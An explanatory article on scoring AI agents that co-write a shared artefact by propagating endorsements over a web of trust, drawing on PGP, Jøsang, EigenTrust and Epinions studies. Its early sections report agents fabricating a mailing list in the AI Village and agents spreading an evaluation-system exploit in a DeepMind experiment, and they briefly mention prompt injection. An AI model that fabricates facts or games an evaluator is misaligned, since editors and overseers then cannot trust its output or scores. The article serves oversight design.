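# Rating AI agents that contribute to shared work by trust propagation over a web of trust

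## Agents, a shared work and a graph of endorsements

A web of trust is a method for deciding how far to rely on a stranger when there is no central authority to consult. Participants record which others they consider reliable. To assess a stranger, a participant looks for a chain of these records leading from someone they already trust to the stranger. Phil Zimmermann introduced the idea in 1992 for PGP, an e-mail encryption program. Others have since adapted it to file-sharing networks, online communities and, most recently, AI agents.

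An AI agent is a large language model inside software that lets it plan a step, carry it out with a tool, observe the result and repeat. Several agents often contribute to one piece of work, called a "shared artefact" here. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project whose contributors use coding agents in parallel to write much of a single codebase. Other examples are a report that agents write chapter by chapter and a knowledge base that agents both consult and extend.

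The editor of a shared artefact is responsible for the result but cannot read all of it, because agents write faster than people can review. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers who try to keep up start to over-trust automated output, tire of repeated requests until they approve them by reflex, and may eventually lose the skill to judge the work at all. So the editor checks a few agents closely and needs a way to use the results to judge the rest. One way is to rate the agents by their endorsements of each other.

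### One agent's mistake as another agent's input

Unchecked passages matter more because a mistake in one can spread to other work. A well-documented case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In 2025, four of the agents were organising an event in San Francisco when o3, an OpenAI model, invented a mailing list of 93 people. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, o3 told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The four agents searched for the contents for four days, although several people told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to reconstruct it from its own mailbox and produced the addresses of the agents themselves and the help desk.

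The error spread mainly through the file. As Reid and colleagues point out, every agent that came across the file took its existence as evidence for the list, so the error kept spreading without o3 saying anything more. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) has a definition that fits what Sonnet did. An error propagates to an agent when the agent adopts it, meaning that the error becomes a commitment or a working premise in the agent's own output. Repeating the error's words is not enough to count as adoption, and an agent can adopt an error without repeating any of them. The paper calls it false consensus when the error's coverage of the whole system stays above a set threshold for a set number of rounds.

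An error's symptom may appear far from its source. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between origin and symptom. In the common pattern, one agent formed a wrong belief about the state of the task and sent it to another agent, and somebody then acted on it. In Magentic-One, one of the systems in the sample, 90 percent of the failed runs contained evidence against the error that no agent used. Part of the problem is that agents compress long sessions into summaries. After enough of these, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, only the conclusion survives, so the next agent can't tell how well founded it was.

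Bad methods spread the same way as bad facts. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems while a shared library showed everyone the source file of each successful submission. One agent discovered an exploit in the evaluation system, which spread through the library and later through direct messages. A group of agents that had first held back adopted it under competitive pressure, until other agents objected. Anyone judging the exploit by how many agents used it would have thought it was good work.

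One controlled experiment suggests that an isolated error does less harm than these cases imply. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in six multi-agent workflows, including voting, debate and a hierarchy, that answered questions drawing on several Wikipedia articles. When a single agent received the faulty input, mean accuracy fell by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. When all the agents received it through the shared task input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The model that scored best without the planted errors was no more robust and lost 21 to 33 points, depending on the workflow.

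These workflows produced one short answer and stopped. An error in a codebase or a knowledge base stays there for later agents to find, so the low figure for isolated errors probably understates the harm they would do in a long-running project. The contrast between the two figures seems more likely to hold there, because a group can outvote or ignore one misled member but has no such defence when the same falsehood has reached all of them.

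### Zimmermann's problem: whose key is this?

PGP addresses a narrower problem, which is how to verify that a public key belongs to the person it names. It uses public-key cryptography, in which every user has a public key and a secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message to a user with the public key, but only the secret key can decrypt it. The secret key also produces signatures that anyone can verify with the public key. *PGP User's Guide, Volume I* (Zimmermann, 1994) illustrates the problem with an intruder named Charlie, who posts his own public key on a bulletin board under Alice's name. Charlie can then decrypt any message that someone encrypts with that key for Alice.

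The remedy is to have an introducer, such as David, who has a good copy of Alice's key, sign that key. A correspondent who already holds David's key can then check the signature. A company might have one certifying authority do this for everyone, but Zimmermann preferred to let all users introduce their friends. He expected each key to accumulate signatures until almost any recipient would find one or two from somebody they trusted.

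The manual warns readers not to confuse whether a key belongs to the person it names with whether that person can be trusted to certify other keys. PGP computes the first, but the user has to decide the second by marking each owner as unknown, untrusted, marginally trusted or completely trusted. Two signatures from marginally trusted introducers count as much as one from a completely trusted introducer, and a cautious user can require more signatures of either kind. The user's own key is valid by definition, and every other judgement depends on it.

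To Zimmermann, a signature on a key vouched for who owned it, not for the owner's character, so a careful user could safely sign even a sociopath's key. Users could rely on signatures from trusted introducers to use a key, but they needed firsthand knowledge to sign one. According to the manual, "Trust is not necessarily transferable". For example, a user may have an honest but gullible friend who trusts the President not to lie, but that doesn't mean the user trusts the President too. PGP does allow chains of signatures, but only through people the user has personally approved as introducers.

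### From owning a key to doing good work

Several of these safeguards no longer fit when the question changes from "Does this key belong to Alice?" to "Does agent B do good work?" A telephone call can settle whether a key belongs to Alice, but reliability is a matter of degree, and an endorser can only estimate it from the work it has seen. Reliability also varies with the task, so an agent that writes sound database code may still be careless with citations. In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, which compares how agent protocols establish trust, Hu and Rong (2025) treat trust as a relation between two agents and a particular job.

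An endorsement of an agent can also go out of date. A key keeps the same owner unless it is stolen, but an agent's conduct can change as soon as its developer swaps the underlying model. It can also change in the middle of a job, because somebody may hide an instruction in the text the agent reads (a "prompt injection") and so make an agent with an excellent record act against its usual behaviour. Hu and Rong therefore warn that credentials can lag behind an agent's current behaviour. They class webs of trust as schemes based on credentials, and EigenTrust, an algorithm that computes one score per participant from everybody's ratings, as a scheme based on reputation. A graph of endorsements between AI agents has elements of both. They conclude that no single mechanism is sufficient in an open environment, and for high-impact actions they prefer cryptographic proof or a financial deposit to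 reputation.

Perhaps the largest change concerns Zimmermann's second question, who is a good judge, which PGP left to the user. A person with hundreds of agents to rate can hardly decide that for each one, so the scheme has to infer who judges well, often from the same endorsements it weighs.

### An editor and five agents

Suppose an editor, H, is responsible for a technical handbook that five agents are writing. Agents A, B and D run on models from developer X, agent C on a model from developer Y, and agent E on one from developer Z. H has had time to check only the work of A and C. The agents have also reviewed some of each other's chapters, which gives the following record.

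| Endorser | Endorsed agent | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| H (the editor) | A (developer X) | 0.9 |
| H (the editor) | C (developer Y) | 0.8 |
| A (developer X) | B (developer X) | 0.9 |
| A (developer X) | D (developer X) | 0.9 |
| B (developer X) | D (developer X) | 0.9 |
| C (developer Y) | E (developer Z) | 0.7 |

Each row is an endorsement, a recorded statement or act by which one participant rates another as reliable. It is drawn as an arrow from endorser to endorsed, and its weight, between 0 and 1, gives its strength. The six arrows form a trust graph. H is the seed, the participant assumed to be trustworthy from the start, and all other trust flows from H. Trust propagation means calculating an agent's score from the endorsements that lead to it.

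The weights have no agreed unit. H's 0.9 for A might be the share of A's passages that turned out correct or a score for general quality, and the difference matters when anyone multiplies two weights.

H has no firsthand knowledge of B, D or E. Two routes lead from H to D, one through A and the other through A and B. Only one route leads to E, through C. D has two endorsements at 0.9, while E has one at 0.7. But both of D's endorsers run on models from D's developer, and both routes pass through A, so if H has misjudged A, nothing else in the graph supports D. E's endorser runs on a model from a different developer. It isn't obvious whether H should rely more on D's chapters or E's.

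### The argument behind a score

There are many ways to turn such a graph into scores, and they give different numbers. To read any of those numbers as a measure of reliability, though, one has to accept roughly the same argument:

1. An endorsement carries information about the reliability of the agent it names.
2. An agent that is good at the work is also a good judge of other agents.
3. This information weakens with distance along a chain of endorsements, in a known way.
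4. Endorsers report honestly.
5. Endorsers err independently of one another.

Therefore a high score indicates reliable contributions.

The first premise justifies drawing the arrows. It requires that A has looked at B's work, can tell good work from bad, and knows which work was B's. The last condition can be hard to meet. Reid and colleagues note that the log of a joint project may be incomplete, that even a complete log may hide the decisive step, and that some failures arise from many individually reasonable steps and have no single author. An endorsement can also be baseless. If the AI Village had counted the use of another agent's output as an endorsement, o3 would have collected endorsements for four days for an empty file.

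H needs the second premise to extend trust beyond A and C. H has checked A's chapters but not A's reviews, so without the premise, H's rating of 0.9 for A gives H no reason to trust A's rating of 0.9 for B. PGP did not need this premise because its users rated introducers separately.

Almost everyone would agree that a third-hand recommendation is worth less than a first-hand one. The third premise also requires a rule for this loss (path decay) that is exact enough to compute with. In the example, the rule has to set how much A's endorsement of D is worth to H, and how much less the longer route through B should count.

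Cryptography cannot guarantee the fourth premise, honesty. A PGP signature proves that David signed the key, but it does not stop him from signing a false key. It also would not stop the owner of several agents from having them praise each other.

The fifth premise permits adding endorsements together. PGP's rule that two marginal signatures equal one full signature makes sense if the two introducers checked the key separately. If both copied it from the same bulletin board, the second signature adds no evidence. In the example, A and B both vouch for D, and all three run on models from X. Suppose X's training data contained a mistaken account of some technical standard. D repeats the mistake in its chapter, A and B review the chapter and find it correct, and D receives two strong endorsements from honest reviewers. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy losses from a shared faulty input, not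 from shared training, so their results don't give the size of this effect, but the mechanism is similar. Choosing endorsers from different developers may reduce the danger without removing it, because the agents that hunted for o3's mailing list came from several companies.

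## Being good at a task and being a good judge of others

H, the handbook's editor, has checked A's chapters but wants to use A's reviews of B and D. Using them relies on the second premise, that an agent that is good at the work is also a good judge of other agents.

A single score for A can mix together A's identity, honesty, competence at the task and competence at judging others. H can confirm A's identity by checking that the chapters and reviews filed under A's name came from A, but H learns little from this about the other three. Yu and Singh (2002), in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management*, point out that knowing who an agent is gives no reason to think it will act in one's interest. An honest agent can also be wrong, which is why Zimmermann told PGP's users to consider both an introducer's integrity and how well the introducer understood key management.

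*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) defines trust in someone's honesty separately from trust in their competence. Alice trusts Bob's honesty about a claim if believing that he has asserted it leads her to conclude that he believes it. She trusts his competence about the claim if thinking that he believes it leads her to believe it too. She needs both kinds of trust to accept the claim because Bob asserted it. Similarly, to accept A's report that B's chapter is sound, H has to assume that A believes the report and that A's beliefs about other agents' chapters are usually right. Neither assumption is about A's skill at writing chapters.

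### Task trust and referral trust

Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, explains the difference with an example about car repair. Alice needs a mechanic and asks Bob, who recommends Eric. Bob trusts Eric to repair cars, which is task trust (Jøsang calls it "functional trust"). Even if Bob can't repair cars himself, Alice can trust him to know a good mechanic and give an honest opinion, which is referral trust. If Bob knows no mechanic but sends Alice to Claire, who recommends Eric, then Alice needs referral trust in Bob, Bob needs referral trust in Claire, and Claire needs task trust in Eric. In general, the last link of a chain must be task trust and every earlier link must be referral trust.

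Under Jøsang's rule, a chain stops at the first link of task trust. All six arrows in the handbook's trust graph record opinions about chapters, so all six are task trust. H's chains therefore stop at A and C, and H can derive nothing about B, D or E. Premise 2 lets H's arrow to A count as referral trust as well, so the chain can continue past A.

In a longer chain, such as the route from H through A and B to D, A has to be right about B as a judge, and H has to trust A to pick judges. In full, H trusts A to recommend somebody who can recommend somebody who writes good chapters, and this description grows with every link. Jøsang avoids this by using a single kind of referral trust for recommending both workers and recommenders. That keeps the notation short but adds an assumption, since an agent might spot a bad chapter easily and still trust a careless reviewer.

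### How PGP kept the two apart

PGP let users decide who was fit to certify keys and stored each decision on the user's own key ring. It left these decisions out when exporting keys because Zimmermann considered such opinions confidential.

In *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, Levien and Aiken (1998) turned the two judgements into two kinds of signed statement. A binding certificate states that a key belongs to a name. A delegation certificate states that its issuer trusts the certificates that another key signs. In their example, delegation certificates link key A to B, B to C and C to D, and D then issues a binding certificate for Jack's key. Jøsang later described the same pattern, in which only the last link is a judgement about the subject itself. No version of PGP at the time had delegation certificates, although there was a proposal to add them.

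OpenPGP, the open standard that grew out of PGP, later added a way to publish them. *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Walfield, 2022) describes trust depth, a number that an issuer attaches to a signature. At depth 0, the signature certifies a key but gives its owner no authority to certify others. At depth 1, the owner may certify other keys, and at depth 2, the owner may also appoint certifiers of depth 1. Suppose Alice gives Bob depth 2, Bob gives Carol depth 2, Carol gives Dave depth 2 and Dave gives Ed depth 2. Bob could pass on only one level, so Alice treats Carol as having depth 1 and Dave as having depth 0. Alice accepts Dave's key as genuine but ignores his signature on Ed's key. Trust depth therefore keeps a distinction that Jøsang's shorthand drops, between trusting someone to certify keys and trusting them to appoint other certifiers.

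### The case for assuming that the skills go together

EigenTrust has only one kind of arrow, which represents both trust in a participant's work and trust in its ratings of others. It rates the participants (peers) in a file-sharing network, where malicious peers answered requests with fake or damaged files. Each peer rates the others by the files it has downloaded from them, and gives more weight to the opinions of peers whose files were good. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, explicitly assumes that a peer that shares files honestly will probably give honest ratings too. EigenBench, a method in which language models grade each other, relies on a version of the same assumption.

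The premise is plausible for file sharing. The main danger there was malice, and a peer with a motive to send fake files also has a motive to lie about other peers. Judging also took little skill, since a user who opens a file can usually tell whether it is the right one. But this argument is about honesty, and the handbook's agents may all be honest. H mostly needs to know whether A can find a mistake in a plausible chapter.

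Writing a correct account of a technical standard and recognising an incorrect one both require knowledge of the standard, so an agent that keeps getting the standard wrong is unlikely to be a good judge of chapters about it. But an agent that gets the standard right may still be a poor judge, because reviewing also takes the patience to check each claim and the willingness to reject work.

### Is trust transitive?

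Trust is transitive if A trusts C whenever A trusts B and B trusts C. In a mailing-list message titled *Re: Perhaps OSI security is not possible in a liberal community!*, Zimmermann (1992) denied that trust in PGP, whose users choose their certifiers directly, is transitive. In *A non-transitive trust model for key distribution*, Herald, Clarke and Christianson nevertheless count PGP among the systems that implicitly assume transitivity, because its users rely indirectly on remote parties.

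Part of this disagreement comes from confusing trust with reliance. In *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, the philosopher Mark Alfano gives the example of an airline passenger who relies on the pilot, who relies on the ground crew. The passenger therefore relies on the ground crew too, but may well not trust them. Similarly, if D's chapter takes a figure from B, H relies on B by publishing the chapter, whether or not H trusts B.

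Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, object to any account in which Bob can add to Alice's trust assumptions without her consent, and perhaps without her knowledge. Alice could then trust somebody she believes to be an attacker because Bob does. They also argue that proofs of transitivity typically need logical assumptions that are hard to accept.

Christianson later worked through such a proof. Carol tells Alice something. Alice reasons that Bob, who trusts Carol, would believe it if he knew what Carol had said. Alice trusts Bob's competence and adopts his beliefs, so she believes it too. The proof never uses Bob's honesty, which suggests a flaw. The flaw is the assumption that Carol's words mean the same to Bob as to Alice, as a counterexample shows. Carol holds the backup of Bob's secret key and is about to lose power while Bob is offline. She gives Alice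 a number and asks her to tell Bob that it is his key. Bob knows that this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice takes it literally and now believes something false, although Bob was right to trust Carol and has told Alice nothing.

Even honest endorsements can mislead. If agents A and B use "approved" to mean that a draft is ready for a second review, an editor who reads it as "correct" will draw false conclusions.

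A recommendation can also fail when everyone understands it. In another of Christianson's examples, Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always given him excellent service. But Carol treats Bob well because she is attracted to him, and Alice gets a worse deal. Overcoming Bias' *The transitivity of trust* makes a more general point. If trust simply carried over, someone who sees a 1 percent chance of a friend letting them down should see about a 2 percent chance with the friend's friend, but people seem to be warier than that. The essay suggests this may be because people behave unusually well towards those they expect to deal with again, so a recommender has seen the friend only at their best.

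These cases show that trust isn't transitive as a rule of logic, but a scoring scheme only needs A's endorsement to make it more probable, by an amount somebody can estimate, that B's work is good. Jøsang takes this middle position and calls trust "conditionally transitive". A given chain is then useful only if the conditions hold, and in particular if the people or agents in the middle are good judges of the relevant subject.

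### An excellent coder that approves every patch

Suppose agent A writes excellent code but approves every patch that other agents submit. Its approvals give no information about which patches are sound. If 70 percent of the patches are sound, a patch that A approves still has a 70 percent chance of being sound. Approval from a careful reviewer, which approves 95 percent of sound patches and 20 percent of faulty ones, raises that chance to about 92 percent. The usefulness of an approval depends on the ratio between the reviewer's two approval rates, not on the quality of the reviewer's own code.

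H could easily miss the problem. If 90 percent of the patches are sound and A approves them all, 90 percent of A's approvals are correct, and A seems to be a good judge. H would have to see how A handles faulty patches, perhaps by planting some. Even a reviewer that rejects a reasonable share of patches may miss the faults that matter, since judges tend to overrate models that share their errors.

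The premise also leads the scheme to undervalue good judges who are poor at the task. An agent that writes clumsy code but finds other agents' bugs would get a low score, so the scheme would discount its reviews, even though they may be the best evidence H has.

### A chemist's opinion of a legal chapter

Now suppose C has an excellent record in chemistry, and E's chapter covers the legal rules for storing solvents. C has endorsed E at 0.7. C may be honest and even a strict reviewer, but its record in chemistry gives H little reason to rely on C's view of the law.

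Jøsang also gives trust a scope, the purpose it applies to, and requires the scope of the last link to fall within the scope of every earlier link. Changing wheels is part of repairing cars, so someone who is good at recommending mechanics can recommend a person to change wheels. But if Bob is Alice's trusted babysitter and Eric is Bob's trusted mechanic, Alice learns nothing about Eric as a babysitter or a mechanic. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) describes trust as transitive with some reduction, and also as specific to a context and domain. These descriptions are compatible only if each chain keeps to one subject.

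Subjects overlap, however. C can check the flash point that E's chapter gives for a solvent, but not whether a small workshop is exempt from the storage rules. If C endorses the whole chapter, readers can't tell which of these C checked. The scope of trust can also depend on the stakes. Christianson quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who would trust the same person to repay ten dollars but not ten thousand. Similarly, an editor might accept an agent's word on a corrected typo but not on a changed safety limit.

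OpenPGP can enforce a limited scope automatically. In Walfield's account, a user can accept a certifier only for e-mail addresses in a particular domain, and the software compares the final address with the permitted pattern. A chapter's subject is harder to determine. Somebody has to decide whether the solvent chapter is chemistry, law or both, and the scores depend on that decision.

### Separate scores and thinner data

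The obvious remedy for the coder is to keep separate scores for working and judging. Yu and Singh did this in 2002 for simulated software agents, which were far simpler than language models. Each agent modeled its acquaintances' "expertise", the ability to act in a trustworthy way, and their "sociability", the ability to refer others to trustworthy agents. It could revise the model after dealing with an acquaintance or with somebody the acquaintance had recommended, so a bad recommendation could count against the agent that made it. In simulations of 100 to 500 agents, Yu and Singh studied how reputations build up and how community size and the share of uncooperative members affect them, but they did not test whether two scores work better than one.

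For the chemist, the remedy is a separate score for each subject. Both remedies spread the same evidence over more scores. Suppose H has time for 200 checks on the five agents. With one score per agent, each score is based on 40 checks, and for an agent that is right 80 percent of the time the standard error is about 6 percentage points. If H scores working and judging separately in four subjects, each agent has eight scores based on five checks each, and the standard error grows to about 18 points. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time would pass all five checks about a third of the time. Checks on judging also take more work, because H has to examine B's chapter to find out whether A reviewed it well. Jøsang concedes that practical systems may have to ignore scopes and the difference between task and referral trust, because the detailed data may not exist and the mathematics would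 become too complex.

A compromise is to use premise 2 as a first guess and let evidence correct it. One of Jøsang's formulas for reputation scores can do this:

score = (r + C × a) / (n + C)

Here n is the number of checks, r is the number the agent passed, a is the score assumed before any checks, and C is the number of checks that assumption counts for, normally 2. H could start A's judging score at 0.9, the score for its own work, and then give A 20 patches to review, half of them faulty. If A approves all 20, it judges 10 correctly, and its judging score drops to (10 + 1.8) / 22, or about 0.54. Approving every patch scores 0.5 on this test, so H now knows to disregard A's reviews while still relying on A's code. A larger C would make the score less sensitive to a few lucky results, but it would also keep a bad judge's score high for longer. With C at 20, A's judging score would still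 be 0.70 after the same test.

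## How trust weakens along a chain of endorsements

Suppose H has tested A and C and accepts both as judges. H must still decide how much of that trust should reach B, D and E. According to the third premise, an endorsement loses a known amount of weight with each link between it and H. Researchers have proposed several rules for this loss (path decay), and the rules give quite different scores for the same graph.

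Suppose H treats each weight as the probability that a link holds, meaning that the endorser is right about the next agent. The weight on the arrow from H to A then means that H has a 90 percent chance of being right to rely on A, including on A's reviews.

### Multiplying the weights

The simplest rule multiplies the weights along the chain:

trust in D through A = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The longer route through A and B gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and E gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The rule assumes that links fail independently, so A's mistakes about D are unrelated to H's mistakes about A. The product is the probability that every link holds, which isn't quite the probability that D's chapters are good, because D might write well even if H was wrong about A.

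Multiplying the weights does not reduce trust when every weight is 1, however long the chain. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Evaluation in Online Social Networks Using Generalized Network Flow*, consider it unrealistic that the first person in a long chain would fully trust the last because each person fully trusts the next. Taking the lowest weight in the chain has the same problem, and it would also give both routes to D in the handbook's example the same score of 0.9.

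One remedy is to subtract a fixed share for each link:

trust = γ^k × (product of the weights)

Here k is the number of links and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, D gets 0.656 through A and 0.531 through A and B. The extra discount makes sense if recommenders tend to be too generous or if some of what they know is lost along the chain. If the weights are already accurate probabilities, the discount penalises distance twice.

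γ cannot be derived from the graph, and testing it on data may not show which value is best. In *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (2004), Guha, Kumar and colleagues applied such a discount to data from Epinions, a website where people reviewed products and labelled other reviewers as trusted or distrusted. They hid one label at a time and predicted it from the rest. On a test set with equal numbers of trust and distrust labels, one version of their method was wrong 21.7 percent of the time with γ at 0.5 and 22.2 percent with γ at 0.9. When they changed only the rule for converting scores into predictions of trust or distrust, the error was 19.0 percent with γ at 0.5 and 17.1 percent with γ at 0.9, so the higher value did better.

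### Cutting chains short

MoleTrust, a method by Paolo Massa and Paolo Avesani, sets a maximum chain length and ignores everybody beyond it. It works outwards from the user one step at a time and discards arrows that don't lead further out. A stranger's score is the average of the endorsements that remain, weighted by the user's trust in each endorser. In an example from Massa, in *Trust-aware Decentralized Recommender Systems*, two people whom the user trusts at 0.8 and 1.0 rate a stranger at 0.6 and 0.9:

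(0.8 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.9) / (0.8 + 1.0) = 0.767

An average does not shrink along a single chain. E's score is 0.7, the score C gave it, and would still be 0.7 if H trusted C at only 0.2, because only C has rated E. Schemes of this kind therefore usually ignore endorsers below some minimum level of trust. Otherwise, they count endorsements at full value up to the maximum chain length and ignore any beyond it.

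Massa and Avesani (2007), in *Trust-aware Recommender Systems*, tested the effect of limiting the length of trust chains on 49,290 Epinions users. They predicted how many stars, from one to five, a user would give a product from the ratings of people the user trusted directly or through others. For users with fewer than five ratings, the average error was 0.674 stars when they used only directly trusted people, 0.820 at distance two and 0.854 at distance three. Longer chains let them make predictions for more of these users, rising from about 17 percent with direct trust to 31 percent at distance two and 42 percent at distance three. Averaging everybody's ratings gave an error of 0.872, so trust information hardly improved accuracy at distance three.

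This test is some of the most direct evidence that trust loses value with distance, but it is weaker than it looks. Each distance covers a different set of users, and those reachable only through long chains may be harder to predict. Across all users, the error rose from 0.790 to 0.856 and then fell slightly to 0.844. The test also measured shared taste in products, whereas an editor cares about correctness.

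TidalTrust, which Jennifer Golbeck designed for social networks, uses the same weighted average without a preset limit. It finds the shortest chains that reach the stranger and keeps only the strongest of them. For D, it would use the route through A and leave out the one through B. This treats a shorter chain as always better, even if it runs through a careless reviewer and the longer one runs through two careful ones.

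### Spreading a fixed supply of trust

Appleseed, by Cai-Nicolas Ziegler and Georg Lausen, is based on spreading activation, a model from psychology in which thinking of one concept partly activates related ones. H starts with a supply of energy, say 100 units. Each participant keeps part of the energy it receives as its score and passes on the rest:

energy from x to y = s × (energy x received) × w(x, y) / (sum of all weights x gives)

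The spreading factor s sets how quickly trust decays along a path. If s is 0.85, A keeps 15 percent of the energy it receives and passes on 85 percent, so less is left after each link. An agent that endorses only one other would pass its whole 85 percent to that agent, whether the endorsement's weight was 0.9 or 0.1. To prevent this, Appleseed adds an arrow of weight 1 from every participant back to H, and the returned energy circulates again until the scores settle. (EigenTrust also returns some trust to its seeds at each step.) In the handbook, A ends up with 19.7 units, C with 17.5, D with 7.5, E with 6.1 and B with 5.4, and H keeps the rest.

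These scores are useful for ranking agents, but they aren't probabilities. Because the supply of energy is fixed, B and D would both lose some if A endorsed a third agent, even though their work hadn't changed.

### Turning lost trust into uncertainty

When multiplication gives a distant stranger a score near zero, the stranger looks the same as an agent that H knows to be bad. Jøsang avoids this with subjective logic, which Song and Barber describe as a way of handling uncertainty in trust relationships. An opinion has three parts, belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. H derives an opinion about E from C's as follows:

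belief = b(H, C) × b(C, E)

disbelief = b(H, C) × d(C, E)

uncertainty = d(H, C) + u(H, C) + b(H, C) × u(C, E)

Suppose H's opinion of C is 0.8 belief and 0.2 uncertainty, and C's opinion of E is 0.7 belief and 0.3 uncertainty. H's opinion of E is then 0.56 belief, no disbelief and 0.44 uncertainty. To get a single score, H multiplies the uncertainty by a, the score it would give an agent it knew nothing about, and adds the result to the belief. With a at 0.5, E scores 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.78. If C had found faults in E's work and held 0.3 disbelief instead of uncertainty, E would score 0.66.

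As a chain grows very long, belief and disbelief both approach zero and the score approaches *a*, H's starting score for a stranger. The rule assumes that a useless recommendation leaves the score at this starting value, which seems right if the recommender is honest but incompetent. The choice of *a* therefore matters, because if H sets it too high, a complete stranger gets a good score.

| Rule | D, through A only | E |
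|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the weights | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Multiplying, with a further 10 percent loss per link | 0.656 | 0.454 |
| Weighted average (MoleTrust and TidalTrust) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Jøsang's discounting, with a at 0.5 and no disbelief | 0.905 | 0.78 |

All four rules rank D above E. But an editor who accepts agents that score above 0.6 would reject E under the first two rules and accept it under the other two, so a cut-off only makes sense for a particular rule.

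### Why distrust doesn't travel like trust

Now suppose that H distrusts A, and A distrusts D. If distrust is a negative number, multiplying the two negatives gives a positive, so H ends up trusting D on the principle that the enemy of an enemy is a friend. Guha and colleagues point out that the opposite conclusion is just as defensible. If H thinks A has poor judgement, and even A thinks D has poor judgement, perhaps H should distrust D strongly. Which conclusion is right depends on why H distrusts A, and a single number doesn't record the reason.

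Multiplying negative weights can also lead to the absurd result that a participant eventually distrusts itself, which happens when the weights around a loop of endorsements have a negative product. A score of zero may mean either distrust or no opinion. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2016) note in *A novel approach to propagating distrust* that it has been hard to model the spread of distrust in a logically consistent way.

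Guha and colleagues compared three ways of handling distrust on data from Epinions, where about 85 percent of the 841,372 statements expressed trust. They ignored distrust, propagated it along chains like trust, or propagated it only one step. In the one-step version, a user disregards the opinions of anyone they distrust but still counts a trusted person's distrust of a third party.

The version that let distrust travel only one step did best overall. Its best variant was wrong on 6.4 percent of 3,250 hidden statements, while always guessing "trust" would have been wrong on about 15 percent. On the balanced set its error was 14.7 percent, compared with 18.0 percent when the same method either ignored distrust or let it travel freely. In one variant that used only direct chains, letting distrust travel freely raised the error on all statements to 36.5 percent, worse than always guessing "trust".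 With the γ discount, however, some variants did better when they ignored distrust.

Jøsang's formulas lead to a similar policy. H's disbelief in C increases H's uncertainty about E, but never H's belief or disbelief in E. For the handbook, this means that if H learns that A is a bad reviewer, H should ignore A's complaints about D as well as A's praise.

In the same experiments, Guha and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't follow chains of trust. If A and B both trust C, and B also trusts D, the method infers that A should trust D. With one-step distrust, it was wrong on 15.9 percent of the balanced set, compared with 16.2 percent for direct chains. Trust propagation may therefore work on Epinions partly because like-minded people trust the same reviewers, and not only because recommendations carry information along a chain.

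### Old endorsements

Time decay is a separate loss, which reduces an endorsement's weight as it ages. H's opinion of A is one link long whether H formed it yesterday or last year, and C's review of E is two links from H even if C finished it a minute ago. A common formula uses a half-life h:

weight after time t = original weight × 0.5^(t/h)

It is usually better to let the evidence fade and recalculate the score than to reduce the score directly, which would cut H's 0.9 for A to 0.45 after one half-life, as if A had become unreliable. Suppose H checked 40 of A's passages and found 36 correct. With the formula for reputation scores, a starting assumption of 0.5 that counts for two checks gives (36 + 1) / (40 + 2), or 0.88. After three half-lives, the 40 checks count as 5 and the 36 correct passages as 4.5, so the score is (4.5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 0.79. The score drifts towards the starting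 assumption instead of zero, as it does over distance in Jøsang's scheme.

Song and Barber describe how trust between people can fade when contact stops, although strong ties survive some bad experiences. Discounting trust by age, as a half-life does, is a poor fit for an AI agent. A year-old check may still be informative if the model, instructions, tools and tasks haven't changed, while a check from yesterday may be out of date if the developer has since replaced the model. H would do better to record which version each endorsement refers to and discount the old endorsements when the version changes.

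### Two chains that share a link

H also has to combine the two chains that lead to D. If they were independent, D would lack support only if both failed, so the probability that at least one holds would be

1 − (1 − 0.81) × (1 − 0.729) = 1 − 0.19 × 0.271 = 0.949

This can't be right. Both chains begin with the link from H to A, which has a 10 percent chance of failing, and if it fails, both chains fail. D's score therefore cannot exceed 0.9. The correct calculation counts the shared link once. Beyond A, D has a direct link at 0.9 and a route through B at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the result is

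0.9 × (1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.81)) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.19) = 0.883

E still gets 0.56, because only one chain reaches it. B's endorsement raises D's score from 0.81 to 0.883, about half the increase that the first calculation gives. The error grows with more reviewers. If A endorsed 20 agents that all endorsed D, the first calculation would put D's score close to 1, but the correct one would never put it above 0.9. D can exceed 0.9 only with support that doesn't depend on A. If C also endorsed D at 0.7, D's score would rise to 1 − 0.117 × 0.44, or about 0.948, which is roughly what the first calculation gives D without C's endorsement.

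Under a weighted average, C's endorsement would instead lower D's score from 0.9 to (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) / 1.7, or 0.81. Either result can be correct, depending on what the endorsements mean. If A and C are each estimating the share of D's passages that are correct, a lower second estimate should pull the average down. If each is reporting whether D is reliable at all, a second favourable report should raise H's confidence. H therefore needs to know which meaning is intended before combining two endorsements.

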